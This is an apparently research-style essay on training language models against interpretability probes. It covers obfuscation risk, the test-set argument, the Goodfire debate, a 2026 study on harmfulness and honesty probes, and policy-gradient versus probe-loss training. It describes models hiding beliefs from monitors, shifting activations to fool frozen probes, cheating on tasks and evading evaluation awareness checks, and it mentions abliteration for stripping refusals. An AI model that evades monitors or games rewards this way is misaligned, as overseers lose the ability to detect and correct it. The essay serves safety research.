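Many safety researchers think developers should not train on internal readings at all. They often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2022 published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In one item, kept in the revised list in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes the thoughts more aligned and partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The detector's reading falls either way, so a developer who watches only that reading cannot tell how much of each has happened.

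The detector is worth protecting because watching an AI's behaviour will not settle whether it understands its situation. An AI that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, including about that understanding.

Yudkowsky was writing about thoughts and goals in general. Elsewhere in the list, he argues that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which training then corrects, but that nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. For a model's beliefs about its situation, this favours training towards the truth over training towards a fixed answer. Training the model to always believe "this is not a test" pushes it towards an error about something that is often useful to know. A correct belief that the probe can't see would satisfy both this training and the pressure to be accurate.

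Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), which Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz says developers should train a model only on its output, never on the method that produced it or on what interpretability techniques show about that method. Developers use those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Apart from his own brain-inspired proposal, Byrnes allows one exception, for language models, if interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect bad thoughts anywhere in the model, which he considers unlikely.

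### Failing to change the belief and losing the means to notice

The objection combines two predictions, that the training will fail to change the belief and that developers will lose their means of detecting it. Either could be true without the other. If training hides a belief from the probe in the loss but a held-out probe still detects it, the training has failed, but the developer knows this and can discard the model. If training does correct the belief, the developer can't confirm this with the probe used in training, because that probe would give a low reading either way. It may also miss the belief if later training brings it back in another form.

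Guarding against one of these outcomes can make the other more likely. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit during training than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to read the model's representations. Refitting the probe every hundred steps lets it detect what the previous version missed. Nanda expects this would make the training more effective, but the model may end up with representations that no such probe can read.

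One commenter disputed this, arguing that if a refit probe finds the belief again after training has moved it, that is no evidence that the next round of training will hide it, so the risk is the same as before. Nanda replied that repeated refitting creates much more pressure against the belief being readable by any probe. He seems right that refitting adds pressure, but it would take experiments to show how many rounds a model could go through with the belief still readable.

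### Internal readings as a test set

Machine learning developers fit a model to a training set and then measure it on a test set kept out of training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants interpretability to be the test set for alignment, with the usual methods of shaping behaviour as the training set. Those methods might reward a model for appearing aligned, and interpretability can reveal this only if developers have kept its readings out of training.

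Amodei argues that developers should be very hesitant to train directly on interpretability outputs in production, because doing so destroys the outputs' independence. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the outputs too often in one production run, because every change they make in response leaks some information about the test into the training. He says this leak is much slower than the one from direct training, which makes sense because a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, far less than a gradient through a probe. His caution applies to high-stakes production models, so it leaves room for the research that Nanda wants.

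An invented example shows how much a check can lose. Suppose a developer could train 1,000 candidate models, of which 200 would hold some wrong situational belief, for instance that nobody monitors them in ordinary use. A probe misses 5% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 800. It leaves 802 models unflagged, and 10 of them hold the wrong belief:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{0.20\times 0.05}{0.20\times 0.05+0.80\times 0.99}=\frac{0.010}{0.802}\approx 1.2\%$$

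Now suppose the developer trains every candidate until the probe flags none of them, and that this corrects half of the wrong beliefs and hides the other half. All 1,000 models are now unflagged, and 100 of them, or 10%, hold the wrong belief. Training has halved the number of models with the wrong belief, but an unflagged model is now eight times as likely to hold it. For wrong beliefs to be as rare among unflagged models as they were with the untouched probe, training would have to correct about 94% of them.

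The better policy depends on what the developer does with a flagged model. A developer who discards it and trains another needs about 1.25 attempts on average and ends up with the 1.2% risk. A developer who would release the model regardless of the probe's result faces a 20% risk without the training and 10% with it. The test-set argument therefore holds only if developers act on a bad result.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) makes the same comparison with more pessimistic numbers. In its example, 90% of models come out misaligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If developers use the test only to reject finished models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they train against it, the chance probably stays at about 10%. This lower figure assumes that for every misaligned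 model that fails the test, there is a similar model that is just as misaligned but passes.

The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but only Alice learns much about who speaks French.

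Rejecting models that fail a test works less well when aligned models are scarce or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned, as the post acknowledges. If one attempt to train an aligned model fails, other attempts may also be more likely to fail. One commenter thought it quite likely that either alignment is easy and many training ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do, in which case trying another idea helps little.

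Evaluation awareness may be one such case. Heidari and colleagues found signs of it in every model they probed, so a developer who wants a model that mistakes tests for real use might end up rejecting every candidate. A probe kept out of training would still help the developer judge how far to trust good behaviour in tests, but it would not produce the model they want.

Repeated training makes the loss worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection. Ordinary training for capability produces bad behaviours, training against interpretability tools removes the ones they detect, and the cycle repeats. Suppose that in the invented example each round gave a wrong belief to a fifth of the models that did not yet have one, and that training against the probe then corrected half of these models and hid the belief in the other half. The share of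 models with a hidden wrong belief would rise from 10% after one round to 41% after five, and the probe would flag none of them at the end of any round.

The essay proposes that developers run their evaluations on a model's version from before interpretability training, and make that version as available as the new one. This preserves a clean check on the older model, but it shows what the later training did to the newer one only where the two behave differently.

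*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about French speakers, rejects a neat division between measures for training and measures for checking. Ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree, so developers are always training on some proxies for it. On this view, some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for checking, and what a developer holds back determines how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost. This is a fair correction, but the invented example still holds, because a measure that training partly influences can be far more informative than one that training has driven to a fixed value.

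### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became a public dispute in February 2026, when Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, published its plans to use them in training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its co-founder Tom McGrath, proposes to break each training update into components with plain-language labels and let developers choose which ones the model learns. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in a pirate's voice will learn both the arithmetic and the voice, and a developer might want only the arithmetic.

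McGrath concedes to the critics that simply removing the pirate component from the update fails, because the model learns it another way, and that naive training against a probe teaches the model to evade the probe. He says modified methods have held up so far, mainly in work on hallucination. He calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", meaning that developers should not try to block what the model is learning from the data.

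He also wants to replace the current routine of training a model, evaluating it, adjusting the recipe and trying again, which he compares to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The test-set argument is more or less a defense of that routine, because the routine keeps evaluation separate from training.

McGrath suggests addressing this problem by using some interpretability tools in training and different ones for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while testing tools can be slow and thorough, such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) or automated agents that investigate a model at length. But he points out that the most successful tools so far rely on a shared assumption about how models represent things, so a model that evades detection by one might evade several. He describes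 all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

A day later, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asked on the forum LessWrong whether the company was managing the risks properly. One participant thought that choosing among labelled components might be structurally different from penalising bad thoughts. Another replied that this would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every component, and that otherwise the pressure would shift to the parts they didn't understand. A third said the plan resembled a very clever design for a perpetual motion machine. All three argued from principle, and none addressed the hallucination results that Goodfire cited.

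Some of the disagreement was about Goodfire's business. In the comments on Nanda's essay, one critic said the real complaint was that Goodfire planned to sell frontier companies help with training on internals. Nanda doubted this because there were only about five possible customers, and each could do the work itself. He also thought the engineering would be too much trouble for a frontier company unless it expected a large gain, though another commenter estimated that it would take a few days. Goodfire has since announced Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it with a method that uses probe scores as rewards.

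The more lasting disagreement is over who has to prove whether a training method is harmless. A commenter on Nanda's essay argued that AI companies assume a method is harmless until somebody shows that it causes obfuscation, and called this an "inverted burden of proof". As an example, the commenter said that Anthropic had at first simply trained on models' written reasoning, and that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to make the case that this causes obfuscation. The commenter expected companies to train against an internal detector if doing so seemed to stop models from cheating on their tasks, even without a second detector that the companies had reason to trust.

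The same commenter answered Nanda's claim that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals by arguing that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning that comes before it, and the activations that come before the reasoning. If the developer trains on the activations instead and the bad behaviour stops, there is no earlier stage to check.

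Nanda replied that internals are too varied for this. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, and if all probes stop working, activation oracles may still work. Breaking the probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact. On the burden of proof, he thought outsiders could easily show that obfuscation happens, but a critic would also have to show that the method fails at its job or that the tool it breaks was useful. Written reasoning was easy to defend because anyone can read it and see its value, whereas he thought internal readings had so far proved important only for detecting misuse.

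If no internal reading is yet reliable enough to serve as a test set, a developer also has to explain why one is reliable enough to train on, since training will exploit any systematic error in it. A noisy reading can still be a useful training signal if its errors are mostly random, but a developer can't assume that they are.

For situational beliefs I would put more of the burden on the developer than Nanda does.

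Developers who train against a harmfulness probe can still look for harm in the model's answers. If they train against a probe for evaluation awareness, they can't rely on the model's answers in tests, because a model that believes it is being tested may answer differently than it otherwise would. An internal reading may therefore be the only direct check they have.

### Kokotajlo's narrower rule

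Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, has proposed a compromise in which developers may train on some measures of alignment, including internal ones, as long as they keep others for checking and never train on anything remotely similar to those.

In the invented example, training against one probe left 100 of 1,000 models with hidden wrong beliefs. Suppose the developer kept a second, different kind of probe out of training, and that it still misses only 5% of wrong beliefs and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. It would flag 95 of the 100 models with wrong beliefs and 9 of the other 900. The chance that an unflagged model has a wrong belief would then fall from 10% to about 0.6%, lower than the 1.2% from a single probe that nobody trained against.

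If the training has also hidden half of those 100 beliefs from the second probe, the risk is 5.3%. The combination does better than one untouched probe only if the second probe misses fewer than about 11% of the hidden beliefs.

Keeping both probes out of training would lower the risk further, to about 0.06% if their errors are independent. But the developer would discard about 22% of the candidates instead of 10%. The case for training on one of the probes therefore depends on how much the developer loses by discarding a model and whether another attempt is likely to produce a better one.

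The hard part of applying Kokotajlo's rule is deciding which measures count as similar. Two probes can read different layers and learn from different data, yet miss the same beliefs from the start, or both fail when a model is trained against one of them. Developers can test for this in model organisms whose beliefs they have good independent evidence about. They can train against one measure and count how often the measures kept out of training miss a belief that still affects behaviour.

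## When a probe is in the loss, does the behaviour change or only the reading?

Harmfulness is a convenient property for testing a probe loss because researchers can judge from a model's answers whether its behaviour changed, without relying on the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, measures the probe's reading and the behaviour separately for harmfulness and, in another model, for dishonesty. None of its experiments concerns what a model believes about its own situation.

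The outcome depended on whether the researchers updated the probe along with the model. With a frozen probe, the models learned to produce a low reading but kept giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers kept updating the probe, although what replaced them was often not what a developer would want.

### How the training worked

The harmfulness experiments needed models that comply with harmful requests. The researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, an old open model without a safety mechanism, and an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Abliteration stops a model from refusing by finding and removing the direction in its activations that accompanies refusals. For the dishonesty experiments, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

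They fitted the harmfulness probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Every token took the label of the answer it came from, with $y=+1$ for harmful and $y=-1$ for benign, and the linear probe minimised the average of

$$\max\left(0,\,1-y\,z(h)\right)$$

where $z(h)$ is the probe's score for the activation $h$. This reaches zero once every harmful token scores at least 1 and every benign token at most −1. The probe read a single layer, the 19th of 32. The dishonesty probes learned from honest and deceptive answers in a collection called Liars' Bench, and read 16 layers.

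In each step of harmfulness training, the model wrote new answers of up to 256 tokens to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. The probe scored every token, and each token added $\max(0,1+z)$ to the loss. The KL anchor used 16 ordinary exchanges. The gradient of the combined loss then updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Harmfulness training ran for 50 steps and dishonesty training for 30.

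The loss used the model's own new answers (on-policy completions), so the model could avoid the penalty by writing something else. With a fixed set of harmful texts, it could have avoided the penalty only by representing harmful text differently when reading it, which might have made it worse at recognising harm. Even with on-policy completions, the gradient affects the choice of words only indirectly. It changes the activations behind the words already written, and the wording changes because the later layers then receive different input.

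The researchers also built a detector with 16 linear boundaries, which they call a polytope. An activation counts as benign only if it lies on the benign side of all 16. In the non-linear version, a small learned network transforms the activation first. The researchers either kept the detector frozen throughout training or, after every training step, updated it (with another 2,000 fitting steps for the linear probe) or refit it from scratch.

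### How a frozen probe fails

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores each answer to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. When the probes were frozen, the probe loss went to zero, but the average score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 in both models and with every type of detector.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations behind harmful answers all lie at $z=+2$ and those behind benign answers at $z=-2$, and the probe's threshold is 0. Now let training shift both groups by −3:

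$$\begin{aligned}\text{harmful:}\quad & z=2\to -1, & \max(0,1+z)&=3\to 0\\ \text{benign:}\quad & z=-2\to -5, & \max(0,1+z)&=0\to 0\end{aligned}$$

The loss has vanished, but the gap between the groups is still 4. The old threshold at 0, which separated them perfectly before training, now catches none of the harmful answers, but a threshold at −3 separates them perfectly. The AUROC is still 1.0 because it depends only on the order of the scores. The model can still make every distinction it could make before training.

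The next layer can compensate for a shift, as it can for a rotation. If it multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $c$, replacing $c$ with $c-Wd$ cancels a shift of the activation by $d$:

$$W(h+d)+(c-Wd)=Wh+c$$

This takes less rearranging than a rotation, which would require a new matrix. Real language models are more complicated, but the researchers saw this pattern in theirs. When they trained against the frozen linear probe, the average scores of harmful and benign answers fell together. The harmful average fell below the threshold, but the two groups stayed apart.

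The shift is an easy solution because the loss has a constant target, so no reading has to stay high. If the same two groups were tests and ordinary conversations, then under the truth-tracking loss the shift by −3 would raise the loss on a test from 0.13 to 1.31 and lower the loss on an ordinary conversation by only 0.12. A truth-tracking target would therefore discourage a uniform shift, even with a frozen probe. However, a model could still keep the probed direction accurate while basing its behaviour on some other part of the activation.

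Updating the probe removes the benefit of shifting. If the researchers in the invented example fit the probe again, its threshold moves to −3 and the harmful activations again score +2. More generally, the probe's own loss pushes harmful tokens up to at least 1, while the model's loss pushes them down to −1. As long as the probe can fully separate the two groups, a token that resembles the harmful examples costs at least 2, however far the model has shifted its activations. The model can make lasting progress only by narrowing the gap between the groups or by writing answers whose activations resemble the benign ones. (The study's probes did not separate the groups fully, so this holds only roughly for them.)

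Probe scores also shift when nobody trains against the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmfulness probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced each model with an updated public version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts that the frozen probe flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

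A changed reading from a frozen probe is therefore only weak evidence of obfuscation. Nor does an unchanged AUROC show much about whether a monitor still works, because developers need to know how many cases it catches, and how many it wrongly flags, at the threshold they use. Recalibrating can take little work. In all nine comparisons in the first part of their study, Shire and Kim brought the false alarm rate back to its target by resetting the threshold on benign prompts, without new labels.

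Resetting a probe's threshold can improve its readings, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines models after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A frozen probe could still distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and a new threshold partly restored its decisions, but that was no evidence that the models would refuse harmful prompts again.

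### Updated probes changed the answers

To compare the methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint from each training run that had the lowest harmfulness score while keeping at least 95% of the original model's performance on three standard benchmarks. They then tested each checkpoint on 40 harmful prompts from a different collection, ClearHarm, and refit a linear probe on each checkpoint to see whether harmfulness was still readable.

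| Detector in the loss | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: AUROC of refit probe | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: AUROC of refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, refit at every step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Non-linear polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
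| Non-linear polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Non-linear polytope, refit at every step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Frozen detectors reduced harmfulness somewhat, but detectors that were updated as the model changed reduced it far more. Giving a frozen detector 16 boundaries did not improve it, which suggests that updating the detector matters more than its shape.

Small differences between rows mean little. When the researchers rescored the same Llama checkpoints for another experiment, the scores rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for the one trained against the updated linear probe and to 0.38 for the one trained against the refit polytope. The checkpoints trained against frozen detectors got 0.58 and 0.67 in the second scoring, so updating the detector still had a clear advantage, though a smaller one for Llama than the table suggests.

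Neel Nanda had left open whether training on internals could do anything that existing methods cannot. The study compares its method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one written answer to another and uses no activations. On Mistral, with the same data for every method, training against updated detectors gave a better balance of safety and capability than DPO when data were scarce, but DPO roughly matched it at 5,000 pairs. On Llama, DPO did poorly even with 5,000 pairs, with a harmfulness score of 0.59.

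However, DPO trained the model on a fixed set of answers, while the probe loss trained it on answers it had just written. Some of the probe loss's advantage may come from this difference rather than from its use of activations. Reinforcement learning with a judge that sees only the text would be a closer comparison, because it would also train the model on its own new answers.

### What replaced the harmful answers

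The trained models rarely refused outright, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints from training against updated detectors. Instead, they tended to reinterpret harmful requests or only appear to comply. For example, a request involving a bomb produced a dessert recipe. One response to a request for a hidden cryptocurrency miner was a script that set variables but never mined anything, and a request for fake customer reviews produced an introductory sentence followed by the numbers 1 to 61.

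The researchers classify that last answer as disrupted text, a category that also includes endless repetition and strings of meaningless tokens. Disrupted text made up a large share of responses at these checkpoints, especially from Mistral. An earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, emphasised benign reinterpretations and changes of subject. The word "natural" in that title seems too generous given how much disrupted text the later paper reports.

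An incoherent response earns a low harmfulness score, just as a thoughtful refusal does, so part of the improvement in the table comes from models that had stopped making sense on harmful prompts. This happened because the loss penalises activations that resemble those behind harmful answers but does not specify a good answer, and the KL anchor protects only ordinary exchanges. The damage was confined to where the probe had been active. The models kept most of their benchmark performance and refused, wholly or partly, no more than 6% of 250 safe prompts.

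Broken answers may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions. But they are weaker evidence about whether a probe loss can replace one internal state with another, because a model that becomes incoherent whenever a certain representation is active has not replaced that representation with a better one.

The honesty results are more encouraging. The researchers used 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of answers without a contradiction rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope. Benchmark performance held up, and the researchers did not see the disrupted text that followed harmfulness training.

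The changes in the answers fit the intended effect. In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether members had targeted critics. Without pressure, it said they had. Under pressure, the original model answered "No", while the model trained against the linear probe answered "yes". In another test, a user asked for a social media post proving that the Earth is flat. The original model wrote one, while the trained model listed the usual claims and rebutted them.

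A model can be honest in this sense and still be inaccurate. When the model trained against the polytope was asked to argue that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, it insisted that the dinosaur had existed, which counts as honest. But it supported this with details that appear to be invented, including a claim that the first skeleton was mislabelled as a Diplodocus.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. With 100 prompts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. For each detector, the researchers also selected the training step with the highest honesty on the same 100 prompts used for the reported score, which favours steps that scored well by chance. The gains of 0.16 to 0.28 are probably too large for chance to explain, but new prompts might well give smaller ones. Scores also improved unevenly. With the linear probe, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for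 disinformation but stayed at 0.60 on questions about statistics.

### What a refit probe can still read

The study found little sign that developers can no longer detect a property after training against it, as critics of training on internal readings fear. Linear probes refit from scratch on models trained against updated detectors reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also recovered high detection accuracy with retrained probes.

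As Nanda expected, a new probe still worked after training against a frozen one, and refitting made the training more effective. He also feared that repeated refitting would make harmfulness harder to read. Over 50 steps of harmfulness training, this mostly did not happen, but when the researchers refit from scratch at every step, harmfulness did become harder to read at some later layers. The workshop version had reported that a new probe still worked at every layer.

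Training moved the representation, or at least the probe that best fitted it. By the end, the updated and refit linear probes had turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting directions. In contrast, Heidari and colleagues' evaluation-awareness direction barely turned in the later stages of Olmo's ordinary training. The comparison is loose because the properties and probe-fitting methods differ, and because many directions can separate the same examples in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, it suggests that a direction's stability in ordinary training is a poor guide to its stability under a probe loss.

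The refit probes test something narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the table, harmfulness scores range from 0.01 to 0.76, while AUROCs stay between 0.84 and 0.90. A refit probe does about as well on a Mistral model that still complies with most harmful requests as on one that almost never does, so a developer cannot use its AUROC to tell whether the training worked.

This is because the researchers fitted and tested these probes on existing BeaverTails answers, which the trained model only had to read. The test measures whether the model's activations still differ between harmful and benign text. A model can recognise harm without being inclined to cause it, and it can also recognise harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful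 instructions hardly changes how it represents their harmfulness.

An AUROC near 0.9 may not require the model to have learned much about harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracks how an Olmo model represents harmful prompts during training, and finds AUROCs of about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including ones close to random initialisation. A nearly untrained network can't have learned much, but its activations still reflect which words a prompt contains, and harmful prompts use different words from benign ones.

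Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of this problem in controlled experiments, concluding that harmfulness probes learn trigger words and patterns of instruction rather than harmful meaning. In a possible example from the September study, a refit probe scored the dessert recipe token by token and gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable in a harmless answer, but the probe may equally be responding to the word itself.

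The headline AUROCs also come from held-out examples of the same kind as those used to fit the probes. The researchers did test other kinds of text. For harmfulness, the refit probes reached 0.91 to 1.00 on three further sets, so the result does not depend on BeaverTails alone. For dishonesty, the AUROC on MASK was only 0.73 in the original model, and 0.72 and 0.69 after training. The study uses the MASK benchmark to show that honesty improved, so the probe was weakest where an independent check on that improvement would have been most useful. All of these figures are for the best layer in each case, which makes them a little optimistic.

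The study's probe loss did not stop the models from representing harmful text differently from benign text, so a developer with labelled examples could still build a monitor for harmful text after training. Labelling examples of a property such as dishonesty requires some knowledge of what the model believes, and labels for a situational belief may be even harder to obtain.

### How deep the change went

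In some tests, a little pressure did not bring the harmful answers back, as it should have if training had altered only the surface of the models' behaviour. The researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer and let the models continue, which often defeats training that mainly teaches a model how to begin a refusal. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, scored 0.59 on harmfulness in this test, while the version trained against the updated polytope scored 0.07.

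Abliteration raised the harmfulness score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against updated detectors by only −0.03 to +0.07. The small changes are less surprising given that abliteration works by removing refusals, and these models had few to remove. Scores rose more, by 0.18 to 0.22, for three of the four models trained against detectors refit at every step.

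The researchers then fine-tuned four of the probe-trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, and all four lost their safety. The model trained against the updated polytope went from 0.09 to 0.83, and the one trained against a refit linear probe went from 0.08 to 0.91. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, given the same conversations, went only from 0.11 to 0.12.

This is the most worrying result in the study for anyone who hopes a probe loss changes what a model is disposed to do. The conversations gave the models no reason to become harmful, yet the old behaviour returned almost completely. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the probe training had made a small adjustment to a model that was still harmful underneath, and that more training overwrote it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe loss, because the original Llama had much more safety training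 than 50 steps with a small adapter. But developers often train a model further after a safety intervention, so they would need to know whether the effect survives.

If ordinary fine-tuning restored a model's evaluation awareness, that would be harder to spot than these harmful answers, because the model's answers in tests might look as good as before.

### What would settle the question

The positive result comes from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which were trained for at most 50 steps and did not deliberately try to defeat the probe. Shire and Kim note in their review of earlier work that models trained to evade internal monitors have done so, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves open how well its method would work under stronger optimisation. A larger model trained for longer might learn to satisfy an updated probe in a way these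 models did not.

A better test would begin with a model organism whose unwanted behaviour depends on a known internal state. Researchers could train one copy against a probe for that state, updating the probe during training, and train a second copy the same way but with the probe fit to randomly shuffled labels. The second copy would show how much of any improvement comes from disrupting the model in general. A third copy, trained only on its outputs until it behaved as well as the first, would show whether the probe had added anything.

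The researchers would then need probes that had played no part in training, preferably of a different type and fitted on different data. They would have to apply them to the trained model's own answers as well as to existing texts, since a model can recognise a property in text without having it. If the training probe gives a low reading on an answer but the held-out probes do not, steering could show whether the difference matters. If removing what the held-out probes detect changes the answer, the state still affects behaviour and training has hidden it from the training probe. If the answer stays the same, the held-out probes may be detecting a leftover that no longer affects behaviour.

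Finally, they would fine-tune each copy on ordinary data and test it on situations unlike those in training. They would repeat the procedure with more training steps and larger models to see whether the held-out probes start to fail before or after the behaviour returns. If the probes fail first, developers could lose their warning while the model still appears to be improving.

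## Does it matter whether the gradient passes through the probe?

In the harmfulness and honesty experiments, gradients flowed through the probe into the model. When the probe's score is used as a reward instead, the training algorithm receives only the score. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda finds this less concerning, but says he does not know how much harder it is to break a probe when gradients don't pass through it.

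### Two parts of one gradient

Suppose a developer wants a high task reward $R$ and a low probe score $s$. For a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is an average over all the responses $y$ that the model might write:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\left[R(x,y)-\lambda\,s_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice. They determine how likely each response is, and they also determine the activations behind it and therefore its score. The product rule, together with $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, gives one term for each:

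$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(R-\lambda s_\theta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{reweighting}}\;-\;\underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla s_\theta(x,y)\right]}_{\text{representation}}$$

Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, use only the reweighting term. The probe's score affects how much they raise or lower the probability of each sampled response, but it provides no information about how to produce the same response with different activations.

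A probe loss supplies the representation term. For a linear probe with direction $\hat v$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta s=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\hat v$$

so every weight that affects the activation $h$ receives a correction that moves $h$ along the probe's direction, while the text stays as it is. Gradient descent can find a shift or a rotation of the activations directly in this way. The reweighting term contains no such correction.

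The reweighting term also shows why a probe reward cannot use a reading taken at the end of the prompt. A score that is the same for every response contributes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[s(x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=s(x)\,\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=s(x)\,\nabla 1=0$$

If the developer scores the response instead, training might favour text that presents the scenario as real, or text that doesn't address the question at all. A model could write either while still believing it is in a test.

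### What the reward can still teach

Leaving out the representation term does not make obfuscation impossible. Suppose a model can respond to a coding task in three ways. An honest attempt earns 1 on average and has a probe score of 0.1. Cheating earns 3 and usually has a score of 0.9, but one response in a thousand cheats and happens to score 0.1. With $\lambda=3$, the net rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{honest attempt:}\quad & 1-0.3=0.7\\ \text{usual cheating:}\quad & 3-2.7=0.3\\ \text{rare low-scoring cheating:}\quad & 3-0.3=2.7\end{aligned}$$

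At first, training favours honesty over the usual cheating, as the developer intended. But a run of 200 steps with 256 responses each would sample the rare response about 51 times even if it never became more common, and would reinforce it strongly each time. If it occurred once in a billion responses, training would probably never sample it. Training against a probe loss doesn't depend on sampling such a response, because the gradient points towards a lower reading whether or not the model has ever produced one.

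Training can also change the activations as a side effect. Reinforcing a response changes the weights that produce it, and those weights also compute the activations. The policy gradient does not direct these changes at the probe, but they may still lower its reading. A developer who compares several finished models and keeps the one with the lowest reading is still selecting on activations.

One commenter on Nanda's essay expected the reward version to be worse, arguing that a gradient through one probe would most likely disable only that probe, whereas what a model learns through the reward would carry over to other probes. The argument has some merit, because a probe loss can rearrange the activations behind a given text and a new probe may still work on them, while a reward changes the text itself, which affects every probe. However, people can read text, so they have a better chance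 of noticing what has changed.

Another reply in that discussion pointed out that developers have long trained models with reward models that end in a linear layer, which is much the same as a probe on the last layer. The reply added that this does not seem to have badly harmed interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model is normally a separate network that does not read the activations of the model being trained.

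### Reading the probe on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used a similar separation in *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper on hallucination. They trained the open model Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct false claims in its long answers about medicine, law, history and other subjects.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, checked about five million claims from the original model's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers used its verdicts to fit probes on the original model's activations. In training, whenever the probes flagged a claim as probably false, the model had to keep, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Other probes, fitted to Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the text was readable and specific. Computing the rewards for the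 first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded everything.

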